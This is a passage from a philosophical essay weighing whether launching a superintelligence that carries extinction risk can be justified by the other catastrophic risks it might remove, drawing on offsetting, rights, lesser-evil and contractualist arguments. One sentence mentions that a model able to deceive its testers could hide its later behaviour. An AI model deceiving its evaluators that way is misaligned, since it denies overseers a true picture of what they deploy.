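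Doing nothing may also have some priority over acting and offsetting. In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) defends offsets even though they probably move harm from some people to others. Mintz-Woo replied that staying at home is a sensible default, just as keeping one's money is the default when a lottery ticket has about the same expected value. If that is right, launching an advanced AI that left everyone's risk unchanged would still need some other justification.

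### Helping different people

*The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, argues that most carbon offsetting fails to make the emissions permissible. In one of their examples, Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside because he enjoys arson, then pays for fire safety in new buildings, which saves at least as many people. His donation doesn't make the fire permissible. In another, a man who drops a brick and catches it before it hits anyone has prevented the harm. If it breaks somebody's foot and he pays the hospital bill, he has compensated the victim but still wronged her. If he buys safety boots for strangers instead, he hasn't even compensated her. John and colleagues say that carbon offsetting is like Marvin's donation and the boots because, given how weather works, it protects different people from those the emissions harm.

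Barry and Cullity can answer that Marvin greatly worsened one family's prospects, while someone who emits and offsets worsens nobody's. So John and colleagues offer a case in which nobody's prospects get worse. A mercenary fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then regrets it and throws them her bulletproof vest, not knowing who will put it on. Although the vest lowers each person's risk by as much as her bullets raised it, she still seems to have acted wrongly.

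Her act in that case may be wrong largely because she fired in order to kill, and no AI company is trying to kill people. Hill describes a case without that intent in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*. A man fires carelessly into a crowd to see how his new gun works, knowing that people will die. The gun also has a switch that dissolves bullets other people have already fired, and he leaves it on long enough to save one person for each one he kills. Like the boater with the extractor, he leaves the expected number of deaths unchanged. Hill says the man should have flipped the switch and not fired. Saving people was so easy that he already owed it to them, so he gets no credit for it under the Moralized Baseline. But if that is right, the boater also gets no credit when running his extractor is almost no burden to him.

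John and colleagues also argue more generally against offsetting wrongs by helping other people. Suppose someone can offset one minor wrong this way. Then they should also be able to offset a slightly worse wrong, perhaps with a larger donation, because a sharp line between two almost equally serious wrongs would be arbitrary. But a chain of such small steps leads from a minor wrong to mass murder, which nobody can offset. John and colleagues conclude that the least implausible option is to deny that anyone can offset even the minor wrong.

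The argument is valid, but people who reject its conclusion can accept a sharp line somewhere. John and colleagues accept one in a related case. They say a normally wrong act can be permissible if it is necessary to save some number of people from a terrible fate, but not if it would save one fewer. A sharp line between wrongs that people can offset and wrongs that they can't doesn't seem much stranger.

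### Which protection would count in AI's favour?

None of these philosophers was writing about advanced AI. Using their theories to judge it is an extension that they might not accept.

An AI that prevents asteroid strikes, natural pandemics or supervolcanic eruptions removes a hazard that nobody created, so it resembles the extractor. An AI that catches terrorists before they release a plague, or persuades a president not to launch a nuclear strike, stops other people from endangering the world. This is forestalling, which does not count in the developer's favor under the Attributional Baseline.

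Suppose, then, that only natural risk counts. The natural hazard rate is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even an AI that immediately and permanently eliminated this risk would need more than 8,700 years to offset a 1% launch risk (1% of 870,000). To offset the launch risk within a century, the developer would have to keep it below about 1 in 8,700. If reductions in every kind of risk counted, the AI in the running example, which cuts the background hazard from 0.1% to 0.01% a year, would offset the same 1% in about 11 years. The moral choice of which risks to count therefore changes the answer far more than most disagreements about how well the AI would work.

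However, some protection from human-made dangers is sequestering rather than forestalling. Hill argues that the switch on his gun, which dissolves bullets already in the air, is sequestering because it removes the effects of the other shooters' actions but leaves the actions alone. A vaccine given after terrorists have released a plague works the same way, and so does clean indoor air. Ord estimates the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 a century, so an AI that removed all of that danger by such means would offset a 1% launch risk in about 30 years. Taking carbon dioxide out of the air is also sequestering, but on Ord's figures, ending both the climate danger and the natural ones would take about 900 years to offset the 1%.

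It is odd to credit a developer for curing a plague but not for talking the terrorists out of releasing it, when most people would much rather never face the plague. Berkey found the same fault with the 1,100 units.

The Attributional Baseline is more convincing when applied to the argument that a careful developer should launch before a careless one does. If the careful developer launches at a 5% risk to stop a rival from launching at 15%, people are safer than if the rival had launched. But the developer is still like the man who pays Ned to stay at home and then goes boating himself, though in a smaller boat. A developer who could stop the rival without launching anything would have no excuse for imposing the 5% risk.

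### Protection that somebody already owes

Some of AI's protection also wouldn't count under the Moralized Baseline. Governments owe their citizens reasonable defences against epidemics, and several nuclear-armed countries, including the United States and China, have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A government that launched a dangerous AI couldn't claim credit for using it to do what the government should have done anyway. Nor could a company claim credit for filters that stop people from designing viruses with its own models, since the filters only reduce a danger the company created. If a government does more than it owes, the extra protection can still count.

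Hill's point about easy rescues counts against this only for protection that the owner could provide without a superintelligence. Once a superintelligence existed, its owner could perhaps stop an asteroid easily and would then be obliged to do so, but that duty would arise only after the launch. The Moralized Baseline is how safe people would be if the owner did its duty and nothing else, and without a launch the owner would have no superintelligence to stop the asteroid with.

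Berkey's principle extends the point to other people's failures. Superintelligence looks valuable partly because governments have spent so little on clean air, outbreak monitoring and similar defences. If they are wrong to neglect these things, a developer who cites the resulting danger to justify a launch is taking advantage of their neglect. On his view, the developer would also have to spend at least as much as it would cost to sequester the launch risk. If nobody can sequester enough other danger to make up for the launch risk, the developer is like a boater on a river for which nobody has invented an extractor.

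### How AI differs from a boat trip

In the river cases, the same man both boats and extracts. With AI, one company might launch the system while others use it to make vaccines or search for asteroids. This difference doesn't by itself defeat the offsetting argument, because someone who buys carbon offsets also relies on others to plant the trees. But the buyer pays for particular trees, while an AI developer may sell access to millions of people and hope that enough of them do something protective. If the developer takes credit for vaccines its users make, it should also take some blame for any plagues they cause.

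The extractor also removes a known amount of toxin, whereas the protection AI might provide is uncertain. Barry and Cullity's theory can handle some uncertainty because it deals in expected harm. An AI with a 50% chance of protecting humanity would count for about half as much as one certain to do so. But Barry and Cullity say the relevant probabilities are those supported by the evidence an agent ought to know about, not whatever the agent believes. Published estimates of the risks differ by factors of thousands, and nobody has tested the protection. By that standard, a developer's private confidence that the benefits will cancel the danger doesn't justify imposing it, just as a boater couldn't justify polluting by relying on an untested extractor he had designed himself.

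Timing matters too. Barry and Cullity admit that trees absorb carbon only after a car has emitted it, but they think the delay matters little. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than 1,000 years, so a one-year delay leaves only about a thousandth of the expected harm. By one estimate, that cuts the harm from a lifetime's emissions from six months of lost life to about four hours. But AI's launch risk comes all at once, while its protection builds up slowly, so in the running example a 1% launch risk would raise the chance of existential catastrophe for someone with five years left to live from 0.5% to a little over 1%.

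The launch therefore resembles Greg's two-river case, with living people on one river and their successors on the other. At a launch risk of 10%, living people become less safe, while people born after a successful launch become much safer. Greg couldn't justify himself to the town he endangered by pointing to the other town's greater safety. At a launch risk of 2%, most living people also become safer, so the comparison with Greg applies mainly to old people.

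AI is easier to defend than carbon offsetting in one respect. A storm caused by somebody's car will probably kill different people from those saved by the trees planted to offset it. Extinction would kill everyone, so the same people, if they lived long enough to face both dangers, could be killed by a failed AI launch or saved by a successful one that prevented a plague. The complaint that an offset helps the wrong people is much weaker in their case.

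Even so, Deigan argues in *Offsetting Harm* (2021) that people can offset a contribution to a harm only by reducing that same harm. Suppose a villain is about to give someone an electric shock, and each weight on a scale makes it more painful. A bystander may add a one-pound weight if he takes another one-pound weight off. But he may not stop the villain and then give the victim an equal shock himself, even though the victim would be no worse off. Being killed by an AI and being killed by a plague are different harms, so on Deigan's account, launching an AI that lowered the risk of plague deaths and added an equal risk of its own wouldn't count as offsetting. Deigan does allow some harms that bring a benefit, such as a surgeon amputating a leg when that is the only way to save the patient's life.

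### One act or two?

A supporter of AI can reply that the launch is like the amputation. The boater could have run his extractor without boating, and Marvin could have made his donation without burning down the house. Each used a good act to excuse a separate bad one. But if only superintelligence can provide the protection, the launch is a single act that makes people safer, and there is no separate wrong for it to cancel.

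This is the best reply to this line of objection, and the critics partly concede it. John and colleagues doubt that doing good counts as offsetting a harm when someone could get the means to do that good only by doing the harm. They think such a person is choosing the lesser evil, which needs a different justification.

The reply also exposes a weakness in the Attributional Baseline. Suppose a gunman is about to fire into a crowd and has a 50% chance of killing somebody. A guard tackles him, knowing there is a 5% chance that the gun will go off in the struggle and kill somebody anyway. Taken literally, the baseline compares the tackle with a situation in which the gunman doesn't fire and nobody tackles him. By that comparison, the guard has imposed a 5% risk of death on the crowd. But hardly anyone would say the guard should have stood back, so the rule against taking credit for forestalling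 can't apply to every act that protects people.

Berkey explains why the guard differs from the boater. The gunman's bad intentions allow the guard to do something normally wrong, but the justification is the safety of the people under threat. The boater uses Ned's bad intentions for his own enjoyment. An AI company may have both kinds of reason, since it could protect people and also make a great deal of money. If protection is its justification, it may take only the risks that protection requires. It couldn't justify launching a year early to beat a competitor to market if waiting would make people safer.

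It is also hard to make everyone safer. In the running example, a launch makes people with five years left to live safer only if its risk is below about 0.45%. Someone who would have died of old age the following week gets almost no protection from any launch. Defenders will probably have to say that the launch makes nearly everyone safer, and then justify it to the rest.

The reply works only for protection that needs superintelligence. In the earlier comparison, an immediate launch left less total risk over a century than doing nothing, but more than a set of safer tools. If governments already owe people those tools, the launch has to be compared with them, and by that comparison it increases the century's risk.

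## Can a risk to everyone be justified by the worse danger it averts?

A developer who defends a launch as a single act that makes people safer claims that it prevents something worse. Many people think the developer is still accountable to each person the launch endangers, because people have a right not to be endangered by others.

### A right against risk

A right not to be put at risk is hard to define. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick thought risk was a serious problem for any theory based on natural rights. If people had a strict right against every risk of harm, nobody could drive to work or light a gas stove without the neighbours' consent. But if they had a right only against harm itself, someone could play Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger without infringing any right, as long as the gun didn't fire.

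The philosopher Judith Thomson argued that people have no general right against risk. She found it odd to say that a motorist infringes the rights of everyone she passes. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, defends the right using two of Thomson's own ideas. The first is that rights aren't absolute. Suppose a man will die without a drug that his neighbour, who is away, keeps at home. He may take it, but he then owes her compensation, which suggests that he infringed her right but acted permissibly. The second is that the good an infringement does must sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right's holder. The man may not take the drug if his neighbour needs it to survive, or if he would merely enjoy it.

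McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. A Sunday drive adds so little to anyone's danger that the driver's pleasure justifies it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as a critically injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without consent is so dangerous that normally no amount of good would make it permissible. Ordinary driving can therefore be permissible even if people have a right against every risk.

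McCarthy also considers a right against high risks only. Suppose Smith can save money by dumping a chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, or in a river, which gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance and so kills one person on average. If it is wrong to use the pond, he thinks, it is wrong to use the river too, although nobody there runs a high risk. Häggström makes a similar calculation for AI, in which a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He won't rest a moral ban on that alone, because it multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss. The risks in dispute here are much larger, so an argument for a ban doesn't have to rely on a tiny probability. A 1% risk is high for each person and amounts to 80 million deaths on average.

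In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek explains how a risk could wrong somebody even if it never led to harm. On his view, imposing a risk takes away options that a person could otherwise have chosen safely. Someone who lays traps across a field does this to the people who walk there, even if they miss every trap. Launching an AI that might kill everyone would leave people with no safe options. But war and plague already make people's options less safe. If AI removed more danger than it added, people could choose more safely than before, and Oberdiek's explanation wouldn't by itself show that they had a grievance.

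Whether a launch infringes rights also affects what other people may do about it. McCarthy thinks people may use proportionate force to prevent a wrongful infringement of rights, and that governments may punish it. Nobody may use force to stop mere rudeness, which infringes no rights. Even a permissible infringement normally requires compensation, like what the man owes for the drug, but a failed launch would leave nobody to provide or receive it.

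### When the lesser evil is permissible

Many non-consequentialists think it is harder to justify creating a danger than failing to remove one. Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but making it would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who couldn't be moved. She thought the hospital must not make the gas, though it may give a scarce drug to five patients instead of to one who needs all of it. A common explanation is that a person's life belongs to her, so others need a much stronger reason to take it than to leave it unprotected. On this view, it is harder for a company to justify launching a dangerous AI than failing to stop a plague. The difference is smaller for governments, because they owe their citizens protection.

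A reason strong enough to create a danger can still exist. In April 1927, with the Mississippi in flood, officials in Louisiana dynamited a levee downstream of New Orleans to lower the river and save the city. They deliberately flooded two parishes, whose inhabitants, around 10,000 people, had to leave. Their defence was a *lesser-evil justification*, which claims that a normally wrong act is permissible because it prevents something much worse. Philosophers put the conditions in different ways, but most versions include these:

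1. The harm prevented is much greater than the harm caused.
2. Nothing less harmful would prevent it.
3. The harm is a side effect, and the plan doesn't use anyone's suffering as a tool.
4. Those responsible keep the harm, or the risk of it, as low as they can.

There is no agreed figure for how much greater the prevented harm must be. Most people would turn a runaway tram away from five people and towards one, but that only redirects an existing danger, and Foot's gas creates a new one at the same ratio. If the danger averted has to be *r* times the danger imposed, the formula for the break-even horizon needs only one change, with *rp* in place of *p*:

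*T* = −ln(1 − *rp*) / (*h* − *k*).

In the running example, AI cuts the background hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.01%. The table shows how many years pass before a launch has averted enough risk to justify its own.

| Launch risk | Averts as much as it imposes | Five times as much | Ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 years | 57 years | 117 years |
| 2% | 22 years | 117 years | 248 years |
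| 10% | 117 years | 770 years | Never |

A launch with a 10% risk can never avert ten times as much danger as it creates, because there is only 100% to avert. So anyone who requires a launch to avert many times the danger it creates must reject every launch above some limit of risk, however large the background hazard. Below that limit, whether a launch is justified depends on its risk, the background hazard and how long the protection lasts.

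A much smaller margin may be enough if the people who bear the risk also get the protection. Most people would let a surgeon give an unconscious patient an operation with a 5% risk of death to remove a 9% risk. Foot's patient is different because the gas does nothing for him. At a launch risk of 2%, most living people resemble the surgeon's patient, because the launch makes them safer. At 10%, they are closer to Foot's patient, and most of the people the launch would protect are not yet born.

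Necessity looks like the hardest condition for the AI argument to meet. After the explosion in 1927, levees broke upstream and released so much water that New Orleans would probably have been safe anyway. That doesn't settle whether the officials acted wrongly. McCarthy, for one, judges a risky act by its expected consequences, which depend on the evidence available at the time. For AI, necessity depends on whether safer tools or a later launch would protect people about as well, and the evidence so far gives developers good reason to try those first. A company may reply that it can't make governments clean the air or make its rivals wait, so a launch is the only protection it can offer. That reply is less convincing if the company can pay for filters, vaccines and safety research itself.

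The condition about tools is easier to meet. McCarthy compares taking a Sunday drive past the house of a man called Jones with playing Russian roulette on him using a million-chamber gun. Each gives Jones a one-in-a-million chance of death, for the same amount of pleasure. Many people think only the roulette is wrong. McCarthy suggests that they are responding to intention, since the driver only foresees the danger and the roulette player wants it. No developer needs humanity to die in order to protect it, so a launch is like the drive in this respect.

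OpenAI has defended releasing its models gradually, partly as a way to learn about their dangers from real use. But if a company exposed the public to a possibly catastrophic system to find out how it fails, the exposure would be part of the plan, and the public would be its test subjects. Whether a launch can be justified therefore depends partly on how much the developer has learned beforehand.

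No developer can keep the risk as low as possible, because another month of testing might always find another fault. A more sensible standard is to keep taking precautions until the next one would add more risk than it removed. In the earlier example of steady safety work, that meant waiting about 23 years. A company that rushes a launch to keep its customers does not meet this standard.

The company also has to know roughly what the risk is. Häggström, who in 2025 thought it was well into double-digit percentages, argues that developers should have to show convincingly before deployment that it is small. He thinks their present tests can't show this, because no finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and a model that can deceive its testers could hide what it would do later. Nobody can prove that waiting is safe either, but a company that proposes to endanger everyone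 to avert something worse should assess both dangers first.

### Rescuing people and giving them gold

Seana Shiffrin's article *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999) asks whether parents can wrong a child by creating it. She distinguishes harming someone to spare them a greater harm from harming them to give them a *pure benefit*, meaning a good that doesn't consist in preventing or removing a harm. A rescuer may break an unconscious person's arm if that is the only way to save her from something worse, but not to give her a better memory, even if the better memory is worth more to her than an unbroken arm.

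In another of Shiffrin's examples, a rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island but cannot ask them first. He drops cubes of gold from an aeroplane, each worth millions of dollars, and one breaks an islander's arm. The islander may be glad, on the whole, to have the gold, but Shiffrin thinks he still has a complaint, because he was in no trouble and never agreed to the danger.

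Shiffrin wasn't writing about AI, but if her distinction holds for risks as well as certain harms, then reducing other existential risks is a better justification for AI's risk than increasing prosperity. A developer who endangers people to protect them from plagues resembles the rescuer, while one who endangers them to make them richer resembles the person who drops gold. Häggström gives a similar example, in which a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising bridge, at a 1% risk of killing the whole family in the back. Any sane passenger would refuse, but might well agree if a flood were about to sweep the road away.

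One of Aaronson's two posts considers getting answers to humanity's greatest questions, which would be a pure benefit, and the other considers saving humanity, which would be a rescue.

Some of what people call prosperity, however, removes harms such as starvation and cancer rather than providing mere benefits. Bostrom's case for launching early rests mainly on preventing deaths from ageing and disease, so Shiffrin's distinction doesn't count against it in the way it counts against new luxuries. There may be other objections to running a risk for the sake of medicine, such as the size of the risk.

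The distinction is also a problem for people who appeal to the vast number of future lives. Shiffrin doesn't think creating someone rescues them from anything, because nobody suffers from never having existed. If a plague wiped out humanity in 2300, it would harm the people it killed, and preventing it would rescue them. For the generations who would have come afterwards, life could be at most a pure benefit. On her view, then, the deaths that AI would prevent in each century count towards the rescue argument, but the trillions of lives it might make possible don't. Someone who thinks extinction is terrible mainly because those people would never exist will see this as a reason to reject her view.

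The rescuer can also be excused for not asking the person, who is unconscious. AI developers don't have that excuse, because most living people have opinions about AI and can give them.

### Jonas's ban on staking humanity

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a much simpler rule, that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole" (quoted in English in Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*). *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) connects Jonas's ethics with his view that the consequences of modern technology are larger, longer-lasting and harder to reverse than anyone can foresee. When forecasts disagree, Jonas wants people to heed the ones that predict catastrophe.

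In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas argues that some gambling with other people's interests is unavoidable, because almost anything people do affects others. He treats gambling with everything they have differently. In the German text reprinted by Gabriel (2018), in *Hans Jonas Textblatt 1*, he says that preventing the greatest evil can sometimes justify such a gamble, if it is in those people's own interest, but that bringing about the greatest good cannot. For example, a statesman might lead his country into a war it could lose if the alternative is the country's destruction.

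Jonas immediately adds that this exception doesn't cover the great ventures of technology. He says people undertake them to keep improving on what they already have, not to save what exists or to relieve what is unbearable. That description fits the "golden era of discovery" that Hassabis predicts, but not a superintelligence launched solely to prevent plagues and wars. A developer who wanted to use the exception would have to stop arguing that profits or discoveries in physics made the gamble worthwhile.

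Even that developer probably can't use the exception to justify a gamble with extinction. The exception covers staking everything that some other people have, as the statesman does, and other nations survive if he loses. A separate rule forbids staking humanity's existence. Jonas thought it arguable that an individual has a right to suicide, but he was sure that humanity has none, because it has an unconditional duty to go on existing.

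If humanity could go extinct with or without advanced AI, Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence seems to favour whichever course gives it the better chance of surviving. But his ban on staking humanity's existence counts against launching AI and hardly applies to leaving people exposed to an asteroid. The ban can then conflict with the duty behind it, and Jonas doesn't say which should take priority.

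In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, a workshop paper about climate change, Rendall (2017) defends Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's survival as a practical rule that consequentialists should adopt. He argues that if they gave the loss of humanity its proper weight, their calculations would usually count against such gambles, and that ruling them out altogether keeps people from taking them lightly. He acknowledges that cutting emissions could also end in disaster, since it could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and lead to nuclear war. But high emissions are much more likely to end in disaster, so the rule still gives useful guidance.

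Rendall would apply the rule only to a few dangers with a well-understood path to catastrophe, since otherwise it could forbid anything on the basis of a far-fetched story. Engineered plagues and advanced AI both have a fairly clear path, so on his reading the rule can't replace a comparison of probabilities when choosing between them.

He also shows why a cautious person should listen to pessimists without necessarily believing them. Suppose one adviser says that your house has a 1 in 10,000 chance of burning down this year, and another says 1 in 1,000. If you give the first a 60% chance of being right and the second 40%, your best estimate is about 1 in 2,200, more than four times the first adviser's figure. With $500,000 at stake, the expected loss is about $230, so insurance at $200 is worth buying.

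The same method can be applied to the experts who disagreed about AI. Someone who gave the sceptics' 0.12% a 60% chance of being right, and the worried group's 20% a 40% chance, should put the risk at about 8%. The method must also be applied to the other dangers, and mixing the superforecasters' 0.62% with Ord's 9% in the same proportions gives about 4%. Giving the pessimists some weight raises both estimates, and with these weights AI still looks about twice as dangerous as everything it could remove this century. The comparison is rough because the figures use somewhat different definitions and dates.

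### The charge of clean hands

Consequentialists have a powerful reply to all these conditions and bans. If a launch really would lower the total risk, a developer who refuses to be the one who endangers people leaves everyone less safe in order to keep herself blameless. In an example by Bernard Williams, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but will free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams invented the case to criticise utilitarianism, but even he thought that Jim should probably shoot.

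Samuel Scheffler raised a deeper version of the difficulty in *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982). It seems strange to object so strongly to rights violations and then refuse an act that would make them rarer. If imposing deadly risks violates people's rights, then terrorists, careless laboratories and reckless governments violate them too. An AI that stopped them might prevent many more violations than launching it would involve.

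One answer to the reply is that the restriction is for the sake of the person who would be harmed. A surgeon who won't kill a visitor for his organs can say that the visitor has a claim on him that the five dying patients don't have, without appealing to his own moral record. This answer works well against a launch that makes living people less safe for the benefit of their successors. It works much less well if the launch makes each living person safer, because it is then harder to say what any of them could object to.

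Another answer to the clean-hands charge is that few non-consequentialists would refuse the risk no matter what the numbers were. If a launch carried a 0.1% risk, removed nearly all of a 9% background risk and had no safer substitute, most of them would accept it as a lesser evil, and refusing on principle would look like vanity. The charge does count against anyone who reads Jonas's ban as absolute. Against everyone else, it is strongest when the gain in safety is large and certain, and AI's supporters have not shown that the gain is either.

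Consequentialists can also object to a developer launching on her own judgement, because her belief that a launch would lower the total risk may be wrong, and several other developers may believe the same. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes the problem that arises when any one of them can act on that belief. Suppose that a launch would in fact make humanity less safe, and that each of ten developers has an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. If each may launch on her own judgement, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A world in which developers refuse to launch on their own judgement alone may therefore be safer than one in which they all sincerely try to minimise risk.

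The curse works in reverse if a launch would really help and any one of ten governments could veto it. With the same chance of error, there is a 65% chance that at least one blocks it by mistake. The curse is therefore a reason to decide jointly, rather than leave the decision to whichever government is most confident or most frightened, but it doesn't support refusing every launch.

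## What can each person object to when extinction would strike everyone together?

*Contractualism* offers a way to judge the risk from AI one person at a time. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no affected person could reasonably reject. To apply this test, contractualists look at each person's *complaint*, an objection whose strength depends on what that person stands to lose. They normally choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest, and they don't let many small complaints add up to outweigh a large one.

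Scanlon imagined a man, Jones, trapped in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match and suffering painful electric shocks. Engineers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes, which would annoy millions of viewers. If enough people are watching, someone who adds up their annoyance might have to leave him there. A contractualist would rescue Jones because his pain is worse than the annoyance of any single viewer.

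This works well when everybody knows who will be hurt. But launching AI imposes a risk, and contractualists disagree about how strongly a person can object to a harm that may never happen.

### Two ways of counting a risk

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless a government vaccinates them. The government can make only one kind of vaccine.

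- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
- The selective vaccine fully protects 999,000 children but will certainly fail 1,000 named children because of their genes.

*Ex ante* contractualists judge a risk by each person's prospects before the outcome, so a child's complaint against a 0.1% risk of death is a thousandth as strong as one against certain death. Frick takes this view, so he prefers the risky vaccine to the paralysing one, and the paralysing one to the selective one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the main argument by considering a single child. If full health is worth 10 to her and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine has an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only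 about her would choose it, and the same is true for every other child.

*Ex post* contractualists look instead at the harms people would suffer in each possible outcome. With the risky vaccine, some child is practically certain to die, and death is a greater harm than a paralysed leg. They therefore seem to have to choose the paralysing vaccine, which would leave a million children on crutches. By similar reasoning, they might have to ban aviation, since a plane will eventually crash onto someone on the ground.

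The ex ante view has troubling results too. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with a slight but permanent disfigurement. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would tell you to spare her. But if the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is where. If the disfigurement reduces the value of a life from 10 to 9.5, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. An ex ante contractualist must let one person die to spare 25 people a minor injury. With only 20 hostages, she would have to save that person instead. Rüger objects that contractualism was supposed to avoid making the answer depend on the number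 of people in this way.

Scanlon first rejected the ex ante view because it might permit a rule under which doctors choose a few people at random for painful, dangerous experiments. Suikkanen (2019) points out in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that such a rule could be in everyone's interest beforehand if the experiments advanced medicine enough. Scanlon has since accepted the ex ante view anyway.

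Michael Otsuka defends the ex post side with a series of cases described in Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (2021). A government can stop a deadly comet in only two ways. Bob Johnson of Florida will lose a leg if it uses the first, and one of 40 million Californians will die if it uses the second. In one version, a dust cloud will kill the only Californian with a certain genetic predisposition, whom nobody can identify. In another, a giant roulette wheel picks the victim at random. Each Californian seems to face only a one in 40 million risk of death, which is trivial compared with losing a leg. But Otsuka thinks the government should spare the Californian in both versions.

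Steuwer agrees about the dust but not about the wheel. The person with the predisposition is already doomed, even if nobody knows who she is, so she has a full complaint against death. With the wheel, nobody is doomed until it stops. He would therefore discount a complaint when the outcome is really a matter of chance, but not merely because people don't know who the victim is.

### When everybody runs the same risk

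Suppose eight billion people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk of death. About 8,000 of them will die. An ex post contractualist sees a nearly full-strength complaint against death, because it is practically certain that somebody will die, while an ex ante contractualist sees only tiny complaints, because each person's own risk is tiny.

If everyone will live or die together, the expected number of deaths is still 8,000, but there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone dies. An ex post contractualist who discounts complaints by the chance that the harm never happens will also find them tiny, so the two views nearly agree.

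A failed launch of advanced AI would be a shared disaster of this kind. Steuwer's dust case doesn't change much, even though a finished AI system's design might already have settled whether it will destroy humanity. In the dust case, people know that somebody will die but not who, whereas with AI they don't know whether the disaster will happen, only that it would kill everyone.

Steuwer uses a shared risk to argue against the ex post view. In his example, a gas released over California has a one-in-40-million chance of becoming toxic and killing all 40 million residents. The expected number of deaths is one, as with the roulette wheel. He thinks ex post contractualists should want to treat the two cases alike, since a death is no less terrible because other people die too. But each complaint against the gas is trivial, because the gas is so unlikely to harm anyone. To object to it as strongly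 as to the wheel, ex post contractualists would have to add up 40 million trivial complaints. It is then hard to see why they couldn't also add up the annoyance of the football fans and leave Jones in the transmitter room.

Ex post contractualists might answer that even a tiny risk of death is more serious than missing some football. Steuwer replies that an ex ante contractualist could say the same and add up the tiny risks from the wheel, which would remove much of the reason to prefer the ex post view. He concludes that ex post contractualists should accept the gas.

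### Does contractualism make extinction too easy to justify?

On the ex post view, a small risk of killing everyone can be easier to justify than the near-certainty of 8,000 scattered deaths, even though the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people would expect a moral theory to treat the risk of extinction as worse, because extinction would also end humanity's future.

Decision analysts found a related conflict long before philosophers argued about these cases. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that preferring to share risks equally conflicts with being averse to catastrophes. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Ben is safe, so exactly one person dies. Someone who wants to share the risk might prefer to give each of them an independent 50% risk, which creates a one in four chance that both die and the same chance that neither does. If only the number of deaths matters,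 this person must prefer an even gamble between two deaths and none to one certain death, whereas someone averse to catastrophes would prefer the one certain death.

A follow-up study, *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, found that a majority of people were averse to catastrophes. Someone with this attitude would rather lose one unidentified life for certain than expose a whole population to independent risks with the same expected number of deaths. This suggests that people other than utilitarians share the worry about contractualism, though popular opinion can't settle the moral question.

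The worry grows when waiting would leave someone almost certain to die. Suppose, with invented figures, that waiting a year would cut the risk of extinction from launching a superintelligence from 2% to 1%. A patient will die during that year unless the superintelligence cures her. She can object that waiting means almost certain death, while everyone else can object only that launching now adds one percentage point to their risk. A strict contractualist, who compares objections one person at a time, would have to launch for her sake, even though launching now adds 80 million expected deaths.

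Some philosophers avoid such results by allowing *partial aggregation*, which adds up smaller complaints only if each is serious enough compared with the largest one. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran 2025) develops a test from the work of Alex Voorhoeve. A burden is serious enough only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear it, even to save somebody else from the larger harm. Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking across a road, and that crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. Harry ought to cross, so very small risks of death fail the test when somebody else is likely to die.

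A 1% risk of death may well pass this test. If Harry had a one in 100 chance of dying on the road, many people would admire him for crossing but wouldn't say he had to. Someone who accepts partial aggregation could then add up eight billion such complaints, which would easily outweigh the patient's. The AI risks that most forecasters worry about are large enough for this reply to work, but a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be too small.

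Frick would appeal to moral principles other than contractualism. In one of his cases, a mining company can either rescue a trapped miner or spend the money on cutting 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. He favours the rescue, though the safety work would save two lives on average. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save twenty, and he thinks losing that many lives would be bad enough to override contractualism. Rüger objects that a theory isn't worth much if other principles can be brought in whenever it gives the wrong answer. But if twenty expected deaths are enough to override contractualism, the 160 million expected from a 2% risk of extinction surely are.

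Aaron James, another defender of the ex ante view, thinks systemic risks, such as financial collapse and ecological calamity, need a principle of their own. In *The Distinctive Significance of Systemic Risk* (2015), he suggests that systematically imposing such risks can be unjust even if no harm follows and no particular person is to blame. He traces this to responsibilities of "Collective Due Care", which arguably rule out deciding purely by adding up costs and benefits, and require a kind of precaution.

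James's idea fits an AI race in which each company adds only part of the danger, though he wasn't writing about AI. People could object to the race as a whole even if they had no strong complaint against any single launch. A duty of collective care would also cover pandemics and nuclear war, so it doesn't settle whether a society should build AI to reduce those risks.

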